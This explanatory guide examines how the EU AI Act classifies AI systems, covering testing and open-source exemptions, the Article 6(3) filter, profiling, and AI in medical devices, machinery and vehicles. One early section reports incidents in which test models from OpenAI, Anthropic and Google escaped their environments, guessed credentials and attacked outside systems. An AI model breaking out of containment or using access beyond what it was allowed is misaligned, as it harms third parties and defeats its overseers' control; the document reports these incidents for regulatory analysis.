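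A reviewer should ask which pre-training run an internal model came from. Access logs can show which teams use the model, in which countries and with what tools. The reviewer could also ask whether customers would notice a change in the company's products if the model were switched off for a week. If they would, the model is probably essential to a service.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

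In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped an isolated testing environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August.

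The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported on 7 September that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. On 14 October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient and had sent them requests. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's public position on 6 December was that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not found a breach by either company. The maximum fine is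 3% of annual sales.

The companies' best defence is the wording of Article 2(8). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the technology lawyer Barry Scannell, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. Both of the Act's triggers require someone to supply a system or model, and nobody supplied these. The exception for real-world testing does not obviously help the Commission, because it covers tests that a provider chooses to run outside the laboratory.

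Commission officials have given several reasons why the AI Act could apply to a model before its release. One told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told MLex that internal use, including this kind of testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. It emphasised to Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks runs from the start of pre-training until the model is retired.

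The comparison with a virus appeals to common sense, but the Act's definitions concern supply, and harming the market is not the same as supplying something to it. The argument from the model's whole life has more support, because the Commission's guidelines require some providers to notify the Commission before training is complete. This argument would work best if the escaped models shared a pre-training run with products already on sale. For a new model the company had not yet supplied to anyone, the Commission would have to show that the duties begin before the event that normally triggers them.

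The Commission already seems to apply its wider reading. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software package distribution service. OpenAI would have had no duty to report this if the Act exempted every incident during testing.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that assessing incidents case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its reading, and thinks the Act would need an update if the exemption covered models that break out of their tests.

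None of this shows that either company kept a model unreleased to avoid the Act. Regulators should want companies to test models before release. But a narrow reading would reward a company for calling a model "in testing" long after its staff had started to rely on it. To distinguish testing from routine use, a reviewer should ask for the test plan, the network permissions and the test's planned end date. A test in a sealed environment with a faulty barrier is different from one with open internet access. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing credentials that it took to be within the test's scope.

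### What an open licence removes

Because open-source developers publish their work for others to use, change and share, the Act gives them two exemptions, which are narrower than they first appear.

| What the developer releases openly | What the exemption removes | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system, under Article 2(12) | The whole Act, if the system is in none of the classes in the next column | Prohibitions, high-risk duties and transparency duties |
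| A general-purpose model, under Article 53(2) | Technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| A systemic-risk model | Nothing under Article 53(2) | All the duties for models, including risk assessment and incident reports |

The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act removes few duties, because it does not cover the listed classes and almost no duties apply to systems outside them. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if its code is free to download. The exemption in Article 53(2) is more useful to developers, but it does not apply to models in the systemic-risk class.

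Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires users above a certain size to get a separate licence. The developer also may not charge for the model, and must publish its parameters, including the weights (the numbers that training produces), and information on its architecture and use.

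Meta presented Llama 2 as open source in July 2023, but its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. The licence also prohibited using the model's output to improve other large language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, objected that month that the licence did not qualify. Under the Commission's conditions, a limit based on the number of users disqualifies a licence however few companies it affects, so Meta could not successfully defend the licence by arguing that nearly everyone was free to use the model.

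A developer can wrongly claim the open-source exemption in good faith, because people in the industry often call any model with downloadable weights "open". A reviewer should read the full licence for the exact version of the model, including any acceptable-use policy it incorporates, and then try to download the weights without paying or signing a further agreement. The reviewer should also check that the published weights are those of the model the developer claims is exempt. If the developer publishes a small model and sells access to a larger one under the same brand name, the exemption covers only the small one.

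## Exempting a listed use from the high-risk class

A company that sells universities software for admissions, a high-risk use in Annex III, can avoid the high-risk duties through the Article 6(3) filter if its software does only a minor part of the work. The research and open-source exemptions will not help it. The filter does not cover systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components.

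### How the filter entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 automatically classed a system as high-risk if it had one of the listed uses, according to Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act*. That rule was easy to apply, but it treated a program that removes duplicate applications the same as one that decides who gets a place. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both wanted an exception, and they spent the autumn of 2023 negotiating its terms.

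The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue*, a note dated 25 September 2023, sets out the compromise then under negotiation. Annex III systems would be high-risk by default, but a provider could use three criteria to decide that its own system was exempt. The provider would then have to document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities could make random checks and order corrections. The Parliament wanted to loosen the criteria further to give providers more freedom.

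Civil society groups opposed any exception. AlgorithmWatch's *Statement with 118 organizations* called the exception a "dangerous loophole" because the company subject to the law could decide whether the law applied to it. Amnesty International (2023) published the same appeal, in which the groups predicted legal uncertainty, different interpretations across member states, and authorities without the resources to monitor developers' self-assessments. They also warned that unscrupulous developers would use the exception to avoid the law's basic requirements.

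Negotiators met on 2 and 3 October, but their talks on classification were inconclusive, according to a later note from the Council of the European Union. The Parliament's Legal Service then criticised the draft filter. Press reports overstated the status of its paper by calling it a legal opinion. Schmalenberger (2023) requested a copy and reports the Parliament's reply in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*. The Parliament said its lawyers had issued no formal opinion, only an informal "non-paper" dated 13 October. The Parliament's lead negotiators kept the filter anyway. According to Digital Watch, their revised text let authorities fine providers for misclassification and kept systems that profile people in the high-risk class.

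The wording about influence on decisions also changed. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) describes an October version of the exemption, meant for "purely accessory" tasks. One of its four conditions was that the system does not influence a decision, such as whether to offer someone a job. The final Act moves influence on decisions out of the four conditions and into the sentence that introduces them, which makes it harder to tell whether a provider has to test for it separately.

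### Why one condition is enough

According to the text of the law in the European Commission's *Article 6*, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This principle applies where the system meets any of four conditions. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions.

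According to paragraph 88 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, meeting one condition is enough for the exemption, even if "certain risks might remain". The guidelines require no separate assessment of whether the system is dangerous, though a cautious lawyer could read the first two sentences of the exemption as requiring a provider both to meet a condition and to show that the risk is low.

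In the same paragraph, the Commission qualifies this. It wants the conditions interpreted narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and in light of the principle that the system should not materially influence the outcome. According to the Act's preamble, a system has no material influence if it does not affect the substance of a decision, and thereby its outcome. A provider therefore doesn't have to measure risk, but relying on the literal wording of a condition would be unwise if its tool plainly shapes decisions.

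The Commission's reading makes a system's class easier to predict. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that neither the Act's original impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines contain a specific method for calculating risk. If providers had to prove that their risk was low, each would have to choose its own method, and a provider that wanted the lighter class would presumably choose a favourable one. But a provider can usually tell from the product's specification whether the software files documents or evaluates them, and an inspector can check the answer the same way.

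Because the exemption depends on the kind of task, some systems end up in a class that does not match their risk. Suppose a university receives 50,000 applications, and an exempt tool files a certificate in the wrong folder for 1% of them. Staff may overlook a qualification for some of those 500 applicants. A tool that misfiled 10% would also be exempt, because how well a tool does the task does not affect its class. Conversely, a tool that scores applicants for a course with more places than applicants would still be high-risk, even though it may not affect anyone's admission.

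The Commission may add or modify a condition for exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some Annex III systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if such evidence shows that deletion is needed to maintain protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection. Both kinds of evidence will be scarce for a while because providers do not have to document or register their exemptions until December 2027.

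### The four conditions and their limits

All four conditions concern what the provider intends the system to do. The European Commission gives examples on both sides of each boundary:

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Can be exempt | Not exempt under this condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
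| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work, or converting an approved text to an accessible format | Checking a finished decision and offering a substantially different one |
| (c) Detecting patterns in decisions, or deviations from them | Comparing completed checks of eligibility for benefits, for quality assurance | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
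| (d) A task that prepares for an assessment | Showing an official the legal provisions and internal guidelines relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

Under condition (a), a system may change the format or structure of data, or sort it into predefined categories, but may not judge its value. Scoring and ranking count as judging. Engineers can easily miss this boundary because developers call a model a classifier whether it sorts papers into "identity documents" and "travel itineraries" or into strong and weak evidence. The two models may have the same architecture, but only the one that sorts by document type can be exempt.

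Condition (b) requires a person to have finished the activity and produced a result. The Commission stresses that the legislators chose the word "improve" over "review". The improvement must not change the legal or economic position of anyone affected. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own example of a tool that flags errors. If an official miscalculates a claimant's income and corrects the mistake after a flag, the claimant's benefit changes. The Commission presumably means that the tool may find the error as long as the official decides what to do about it. Even so, a provider could build a tool that looks only for overpayments, and claimants as a group would lose money even if every flag were accurate.

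Condition (c) allows the system the largest role, because a person may change a completed decision after seeing how it differs from earlier ones. The Commission limits this role in three ways: the person must have finished the assessment, the tool may only compare it with past decisions, and a human must properly review any discrepancy before it affects the result. The tool should also provide information about any discrepancy it flags. None of these limits concerns the quality of the past decisions. If a benefits office has wrongly rejected a certain kind of claim for years, the tool will flag the first correct approval as a discrepancy.

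Condition (d) covers work done before the assessment begins, such as the indexing, searching, processing and linking listed in the preamble. A narrow procedural task can also occur during the assessment. The Commission looks at the task's role in the process and how close it comes to the final human decision. General information can be preparatory, but a recommendation or evaluation of the specific case cannot.

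The case for exempting search is weaker than for the other examples, because a search engine normally puts the most relevant results first. An employer who searches 3,000 CVs for a "reliable project manager" therefore gets something very like a ranking. The Commission's explanation of condition (d) leaves open how much ordering a search tool may do. A provider would have a stronger case if the tool found every CV containing the search terms and listed them alphabetically, though recruiters would probably like it less.

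The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's guidelines, even though these are not binding. The exact wording of the examples will therefore matter a great deal. According to CADE, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe has warned that several of the examples could lead to the Act being applied inconsistently.

### Systems that profile people

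Bertolini et al. compare classification under Article 6 to the riddle of the Sphinx. The profiling rule is one reason classification is difficult, because it is an exception to an exception. A provider that shows its Annex III system meets one of the four conditions must also show that the system does not profile people. An Annex III system that does profile people is high-risk, however minor its task.

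The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their work performance, health, interests or behaviour. Processing by an AI system is always automated, so the provider only has to check whether the data are personal and whether the system evaluates the person. The European Commission says that evaluation involves some prediction, assessment or judgement. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using those groups to predict how they will behave would be. A customs tool that estimates which shipments break the rules does not profile anyone if it evaluates only the goods.

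Profiling can make a tool high-risk even when the person profiled isn't the one the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for deviations from an employer's past hiring decisions and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews to explain them. Condition (c) might otherwise exempt this tool, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

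This casts doubt on one of the preamble's examples, which suggests that a tool that detects anomalies in a teacher's grading pattern can be exempt. How a teacher grades is part of their performance at work, which is on the list of personal aspects. The Commission's benefits example suggests how such a tool could still be exempt, since the tool in that example does not evaluate staff. A provider of the grading tool should probably report which grades look inconsistent, without compiling a record of which teachers are harsh.

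A provider may try to avoid the rule by claiming that its system evaluates a file instead of a person. It could rename an applicant's score "application strength" and cite the customs example. That argument is unconvincing because an application consists largely of information about the applicant, and judging someone's marks and essays means judging their ability. A reviewer should check which data fields affect the score and whether the score stays in the applicant's record.

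The rule also covers some harmless functions. Suppose an admissions tool does nothing but file documents and predict which language each applicant prefers for letters. Preferences are personal aspects, so on a literal reading the prediction makes the tool high-risk. The provider can easily avoid this by asking for the applicant's preferred language on the form.

### A university admissions tool in three versions

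Suppose a company sells universities a tool that reads applications and supporting documents in many formats and languages, and each new version adds a function.

The first version sorts applications into folders for bachelor's, master's and doctoral programmes. The European Commission gives almost the same example of a system that meets condition (a), provided that it relies on information in the application and does not evaluate suitability. The Commission evidently thinks such a tool needs the exemption, so it would be safer for the company to document and register it than to argue that sorting has nothing to do with determining admission and so falls outside Annex III.

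The tool may file an application under the level the applicant has applied for. But if it works out from the applicant's record which level would suit them, it is evaluating the applicant. It may then also fall under a separate entry in Annex III, on assessing the level of education appropriate for a person.

The second version also flags incomplete forms so that the university can return them. The Commission accepts that this can also be a narrow procedural task. Checking whether a transcript is attached is procedural, but deciding that a personal statement is too thin to count as complete requires judgement. The company would also go beyond the example if the tool rejected incomplete applications or hid them from staff.

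Even a purely procedural check can do serious harm. If the tool fails to recognise a foreign transcript and the university returns the form the day before the deadline, the applicant may lose a place. The preamble's definition of material influence fits this case poorly, because the error changes the outcome without affecting anyone's judgement of the application's substance. The tool could keep its exemption even though this error matters more to the applicant than a slightly inaccurate score would.

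The third version is not exempt, because it predicts each applicant's first-year marks and ranks applicants by the predictions. Ranking is not a narrow procedural task, and a prediction about a particular applicant is too specific to be preparatory. Conditions (b) and (c) do not apply because nobody has yet completed an assessment. Even if one of the conditions did apply, the tool would be high-risk because it uses personal data to predict ability, which is profiling. Having an admissions officer approve the list would not make the tool exempt.

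Sorting and checking also become part of a high-risk system if the company sells all three functions as one product. The company could still offer the second version separately to universities that do their own ranking, but it could not credibly call the sorter separate if the ranking function uses the sorter's folders to decide which applicants to compare.

If the company replaces the list with green and amber labels, or calls it a "review queue", a reviewer can still test whether the tool ranks applicants. The reviewer submits two complete applications for the same programme that differ only in their marks. If the one with better marks consistently gets a better label or an earlier place in the queue, the tool is ranking applicants.

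### The assessment the provider must keep

The Act doesn't prescribe the contents of the written assessment that Article 6(4) requires before launch, but the Commission's draft lists four parts. For the second version of the admissions tool, the company could write:

1. **Intended purpose.** The tool reads applications to bachelor's, master's and doctoral programmes. It files each application under the level the applicant has selected and lists any required document that is missing, so that staff can request it. Universities must not use either output to select or reject applicants.
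2. **Why the system falls under Annex III.** Universities use the tool as part of their admissions process, and point 3(a) of Annex III covers systems for determining access or admission to education.
3. **Which condition applies, and why.** Both functions are narrow procedural tasks under Article 6(3)(a). The folders are fixed, and each university supplies its own list of required documents. The tool does not score, rank, hide or reject applications. Filing is also a preparatory task under Article 6(3)(d), because it takes place before staff assess an application.
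4. **Why the system does not profile people.** The tool processes personal data only to find the selected level and to check which documents are present. It does not predict or judge an applicant's ability, interests or behaviour.

The company could not honestly write the fourth part for the version that ranks applicants. For the other two versions, the assessment is short enough to write in an afternoon, which helps an honest provider but also leaves a dishonest one little to fabricate. None of the four parts requires error rates, test results or the number of people affected. This follows from paragraph 88, since a provider that does not have to assess the actual risk has no reason to record it.

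A reviewer should therefore compare the document with the product. The third part is the easiest to check, because it contains factual claims about what the software does. An assessment that repeats the words "narrow procedural task" without describing the output is a warning sign. So is one written after launch, or one that describes a version the company no longer sells.

### The dispute over public registration

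The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed dropping the duty to register exempted systems in the EU database while keeping the written assessment. The Commission wanted to reduce the burden on providers whose systems perform only narrow or procedural tasks. It argued that the proposal as a whole would not affect fundamental rights because it did not change which systems the Act regulates or the substantive requirements for them. It expected the whole package to save roughly €297 million to €433 million, but that estimate does not show the cost of registration alone.

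The Commission's position is defensible, because a company that sells a duplicate detector gains nothing by registering it, and thousands of entries for harmless tools could make the database harder to search. Authorities could still have demanded the written assessment, but they would first have had to find out that the system existed.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of national regulators, opposed the change in a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned that it would weaken accountability and encourage providers to "unduly claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny". DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026) notes that they expected only marginal administrative savings. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus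 on AI* reports that they were also concerned about buyers, because organisations that deploy a system can use the database to check how its provider has classified it.

The legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council both restored the registration requirement. In the preamble to the final regulation, the European Union describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but calls for simpler and more proportionate content. Under the amendment, providers no longer have to submit a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk or a list of the member states where it is available. They must still enter the system's intended purpose and the condition they rely on for the exemption.

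The summary of grounds was probably the more valuable of the two for public scrutiny. Without it, a student or journalist can see that a company considers its admissions tool to perform a narrow procedural task, but not why. An authority can request the full reasoning, but the database no longer shows which exempted systems are on sale in the authority's country. A university can still compare the registered purpose with the sales presentation. If the entry describes sorting but the provider advertises "the best candidates first", the university should ask the provider to explain.

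Some critics think the underlying problem is self-assessment, which registration makes more visible but does not remove. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that lobbying left the Act too reliant on self-regulation and self-certification, with weak oversight and far-reaching exceptions. The filter fits that description because no authority has to approve an exemption before the system goes on sale.

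Defenders of the filter can reply that prior approval would delay many harmless products and occupy officials who could be investigating dangerous ones. An authority can also reclassify a system later and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. This is a fair answer if authorities check often enough that a provider can expect to lose more than it gains from a false claim. In 2023, the 118 organisations doubted that they would.

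Registration gives those authorities a starting point, but only for providers who accept that their system has an Annex III use. A provider that convinces itself that its "applicant insights" product is unrelated to admissions won't write an assessment or register. To find that product, an authority would have to look outside the database, for example in universities' purchasing records or in complaints from applicants.

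## Classifying AI inside medical devices, machines and vehicles

AI inside a lift or an insulin pump can be high-risk under the AI Act even if Annex III doesn't list its use. Article 6(1) sets a separate test for regulated products, and half of that test depends on the law that governs the product's safety. A manufacturer can therefore leave the AI Act's high-risk class without changing the AI if the product moves to a lighter class under that other law.

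### The two conditions of Article 6(1)

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent organisation, usually an officially designated "notified body", checks it before sale. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, AI supplied separately from the product, as a software update, an add-on or a remote service, can also qualify, so a manufacturer that reviews only what ships with the product will miss it.

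The duties for high-risk AI in a product depend heavily on which of the two sections of the AI Act's Annex I covers the product. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Act's high-risk duties apply alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, Article 6(1) still determines whether the AI is high-risk, but almost none of the duties apply directly. Instead, lawmakers have to write similar requirements into the product law.

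### Safety components by intent and by failure

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The European Commission notes that the provider has a high degree of control over the first test, which depends on intended purpose. The second test depends on how the product behaves when the AI goes wrong. The Commission's examples include:

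| AI system | Does the provider intend a safety function? | Could a failure endanger anyone? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system that stops a robot when a person comes near | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently | No | Yes, if the design allows a fault to cause carbon monoxide, explosion or fire | Yes |
| Software that times a lift's doors | Possibly not | Yes | Yes |
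| Software that schedules heating around a family's habits | No | No, only discomfort or higher bills | No |
| Music recommender in a connected toy | No | No | No |

The boiler software and the heating scheduler both save energy, and they are in different classes only because their faults have different consequences. A manufacturer could legitimately take the boiler software out of its class by fitting an independent cut-off that stops the burner whatever the software does, which costs money but makes the boiler safer. Renaming the software an "efficiency assistant" costs almost nothing, but does not change the result of the failure test.

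The Digital Omnibus narrowed the first test in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A new Article 6(1a) adds that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. The European Union was worried about over-classification and also said the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply. It stressed that AI does not gain a safety function just by operating inside a regulated product.

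The change is smaller than it sounds, because the failure test remains in the definition and Article 6(1b) repeats it as an exception to the new exclusion. Before the amendment, the Commission had interpreted "safety function" in nearly the same way in its May draft.

Some summaries of the amendment leave out the exception. ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, tells its members that systems used solely for convenience, performance or general assistance are "explicitly excluded from high-risk classifications", without mentioning the failure test. A developer who relied on this could misclassify a lane assistance system in good faith. The Commission gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component, even if the provider intends it only to improve the driving experience, because it could steer the car into a collision.

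The new wording also leaves unclear whether Article 6(1) covers software that endangers only property. Article 3(14) covers danger to "persons or property", while Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". Suppose energy-saving software in a pleasure boat could fail and flood the boat while it is moored and empty. Article 6(1a) might exclude this software, and Article 6(1b) might not bring it back in, because only property is at risk. The preamble refers to the health and safety "of persons or property", which favours reading Article 6(1b) to include property, but a provider could argue for the narrower reading.

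Manufacturers also carry out the failure analysis themselves. The Commission says the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility but sets no minimum probability, so a manufacturer that wants the lighter class may be tempted to call a hazard remote. A reviewer can compare the AI Act assessment with the risk analysis the manufacturer prepared under the product law. If the manufacturer listed a software fault as a possible cause of burns in the risk analysis but called the same software a comfort feature in the AI Act assessment, one of the documents is wrong.

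### Products that need an outside check

EU product laws offer several assessment procedures. Under the lightest, called module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. Under others, a notified body examines the design, the production or both. Some laws allow module A for certain products only if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards, official technical standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements.

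In the European Commission's view, a toymaker that uses this option can choose the assessment procedure but not the risk class, so the AI in its toy can still be high-risk even though the toymaker may never deal with a notified body. The preamble to the EU's 2025 toy safety law explicitly supports this reading. The wording of Article 6(1) is less clear, because a toymaker that can lawfully skip third-party assessment could reasonably conclude that its toy is not "required to undergo" it.

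Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI component does not oblige a manufacturer to hire a notified body if the product law lets the manufacturer rely on standards. The manufacturer must then also apply standards or common specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements. A new Article 6(1c) excludes products that need an outside check solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference. Without this exclusion, a connected product could meet the second condition for high-risk status because of its antenna.

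### Medical software in a lower device class

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro* explains that a device's class depends on its intended purpose and inherent risks, and determines whether a notified body must assess it. Software in Class I normally needs no such assessment, so it is not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, whose second condition is that the product must undergo third-party assessment.

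Very little software currently benefits from this because, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the regulation's Rule 11 on software leaves virtually no medical software in Class I. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would rewrite the rule. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) describes the key benefit for devices that move to a lower class as no longer needing notified body assessment.

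Suppose a company sells an asthma app with a model that uses symptoms and inhaler use to estimate how well a patient's asthma is controlled. In Class IIa, a notified body assesses the app and the AI Act treats it as high-risk. If a new Rule 11 put the app in Class I, the company would no longer need the assessment or have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties on matters such as training data and logging, even though the app and its patients had not changed. Software with an Annex III use, such as triage of emergency patients, would still be high-risk because of that use.

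This would not be category arbitrage, because lawmakers would have moved the app. But linking the two laws gives a company more reason to get its app into Class I instead of Class IIa, since it would save the cost of complying with both. The company might change the app's stated purpose from "assesses asthma control" to "records symptoms". If the app still displays a red warning when the model estimates that a patient is getting worse, patients face the same risk from a wrong estimate. A reviewer should therefore look at the app's screens and notifications as well as its stated purpose.

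Lawyers disagree about how much medical software the new rule would move into Class I. According to LexBlog, more software could fall into that class, which could reduce the AI Act's reach. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and expects almost all medical software to remain in Class IIa or above. Experts at a February conference where Commission policy officer Nada Alkhayat presented the plans thought the changes would clarify how software is classified, according to *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

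The disagreement would matter much less if another part of the proposal became law. That part would move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which would remove the AI Act's high-risk duties for devices in every class. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* notes that the duties would return only if the Commission adopted a further act, and that no draft existed. The firm suggests that patients might lose little, because device law already regulates software, including AI. In the preamble to the Omnibus, however, the European Union says that the AI Act addresses risks such as bias and unpredictable model behaviour, and so complements product laws without duplicating them.

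Medical Device Network reports that the Parliament backed the move on 26 March 2026, and quotes a commentator who welcomed it but expected a "disorderly transition". The final Omnibus still left medical devices in Section A. It requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties can be limited because a product law already gives equivalent protection.

The separate device reform is still under negotiation. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the Parliament's health committee has adopted its position. On 3 December 2026, the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members, who sell such checks, have a commercial interest in the outcome, as do the manufacturers who would no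 longer have to buy them. Until a reform passes, providers should plan on the current Rule 11 and Section A.

### Machinery's move to the sectoral track

The Omnibus has already moved machinery to Section B, the same change the Commission proposed for medical devices. The European Union's stated reason was that applying the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act together might lead to overlaps. The European Parliament approved the package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and listed the end of overlapping machinery rules among its main results.

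The online guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. The law partly supports this description. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. The medical proposal would allow the Commission to do something similar but would not require it.

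One objection is that protection now depends on the Commission finishing on time, and the EU has already missed deadlines for the AI Act's standards. Another is that the list of rules to be carried over leaves out Article 26, which sets duties for deployers. Under that article, a factory using a high-risk robot would have had to assign competent staff to oversee it. Workplace safety law may impose some of the same duties, but the Omnibus does not require the Commission to add the missing ones.

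The transfer also creates a new boundary under the AI Act between machinery and medical devices. A powered exoskeleton for warehouse workers is normally machinery, whereas one for stroke patients is a medical device. If the AI in both is high-risk, the Act's duties apply directly only to the medical device. A company could try to avoid those duties by selling an exoskeleton as a lifting aid while also promoting it to rehabilitation clinics.

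### American exclusions for medical software

American law has a longer record of disputes over this kind of boundary. In 2016 Congress excluded several types of software from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot regulate them as devices. One exclusion covers clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations based on medical information. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

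In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software generally did not qualify for exemption from device rules if it offered a single specific recommendation rather than a list of options. A developer could try to qualify by adding two options that no doctor would choose, which would make patients no safer. The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 reduces this incentive. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions.

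Another exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, relied on it for Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that gives users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The FDA rejected this classification in a July 2025 warning letter, reasoning that measuring blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure and that a wrong reading could have serious consequences. WHOOP publicly maintained that the feature was for wellness.

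WHOOP's marketing made its position harder to defend. The company offered its blood pressure feature on a band called the WHOOP MG, which it promoted as "medical-grade". The name had some basis, because the band also had an electrocardiogram (ECG) feature that the FDA had cleared. But a buyer could easily assume that the blood pressure estimates were medical-grade too.

Six months later, the FDA changed its policy. Under its January 2026 guidance on wellness products, a non-invasive wearable can estimate blood pressure and still be a wellness product if the maker intends the estimates solely for wellness. The product must not claim to diagnose disease, replace an authorised device or prompt specific medical action, and values that resemble clinical readings need validation. A feature like WHOOP's could therefore qualify, depending on its claims and evidence. The risk of a wrong reading is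 the same as in July 2025, but the validation requirement at least addresses it, which a rule based only on claims would not.

### Driving automation levels

The standards organisation SAE International divides driving automation into six levels, which many regulators use:

| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The human drives, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency interventions |
| 1 | The system either steers or controls speed, and the human does the rest |
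| 2 | The system steers and controls speed, but the human must supervise constantly |
| 3 | The system drives in certain conditions, and the human must take over when asked |
| 4 | The system drives in certain conditions and needs no human to take over |
| 5 | The system drives wherever a human could |

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for regulation. California's rules for autonomous vehicles, for example, start at Level 3. Under SAE's standard, manufacturers assign a level, rather than measure it, based on what they designed the feature to do. A car that can handle a whole journey by itself is still Level 2 if its manufacturer designed it for constant supervision. The company that assigns the level also has the most to gain from a low one, as with intended purpose under the AI Act.

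### Uber's test cars in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in modified Volvos, without the state permit for testing autonomous vehicles. California defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without a human's active physical control or monitoring. Uber argued that its cars did not meet this definition because an employee had to monitor them at all times, and compared their technology to the driver-assistance systems that consumers could buy.

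California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Uber the same day that it needed a permit, which 20 other companies already had. The state's testing rules required a trained driver in the car, so if a supervising driver were enough to take a car out of the class, hardly any test car would have needed a permit.

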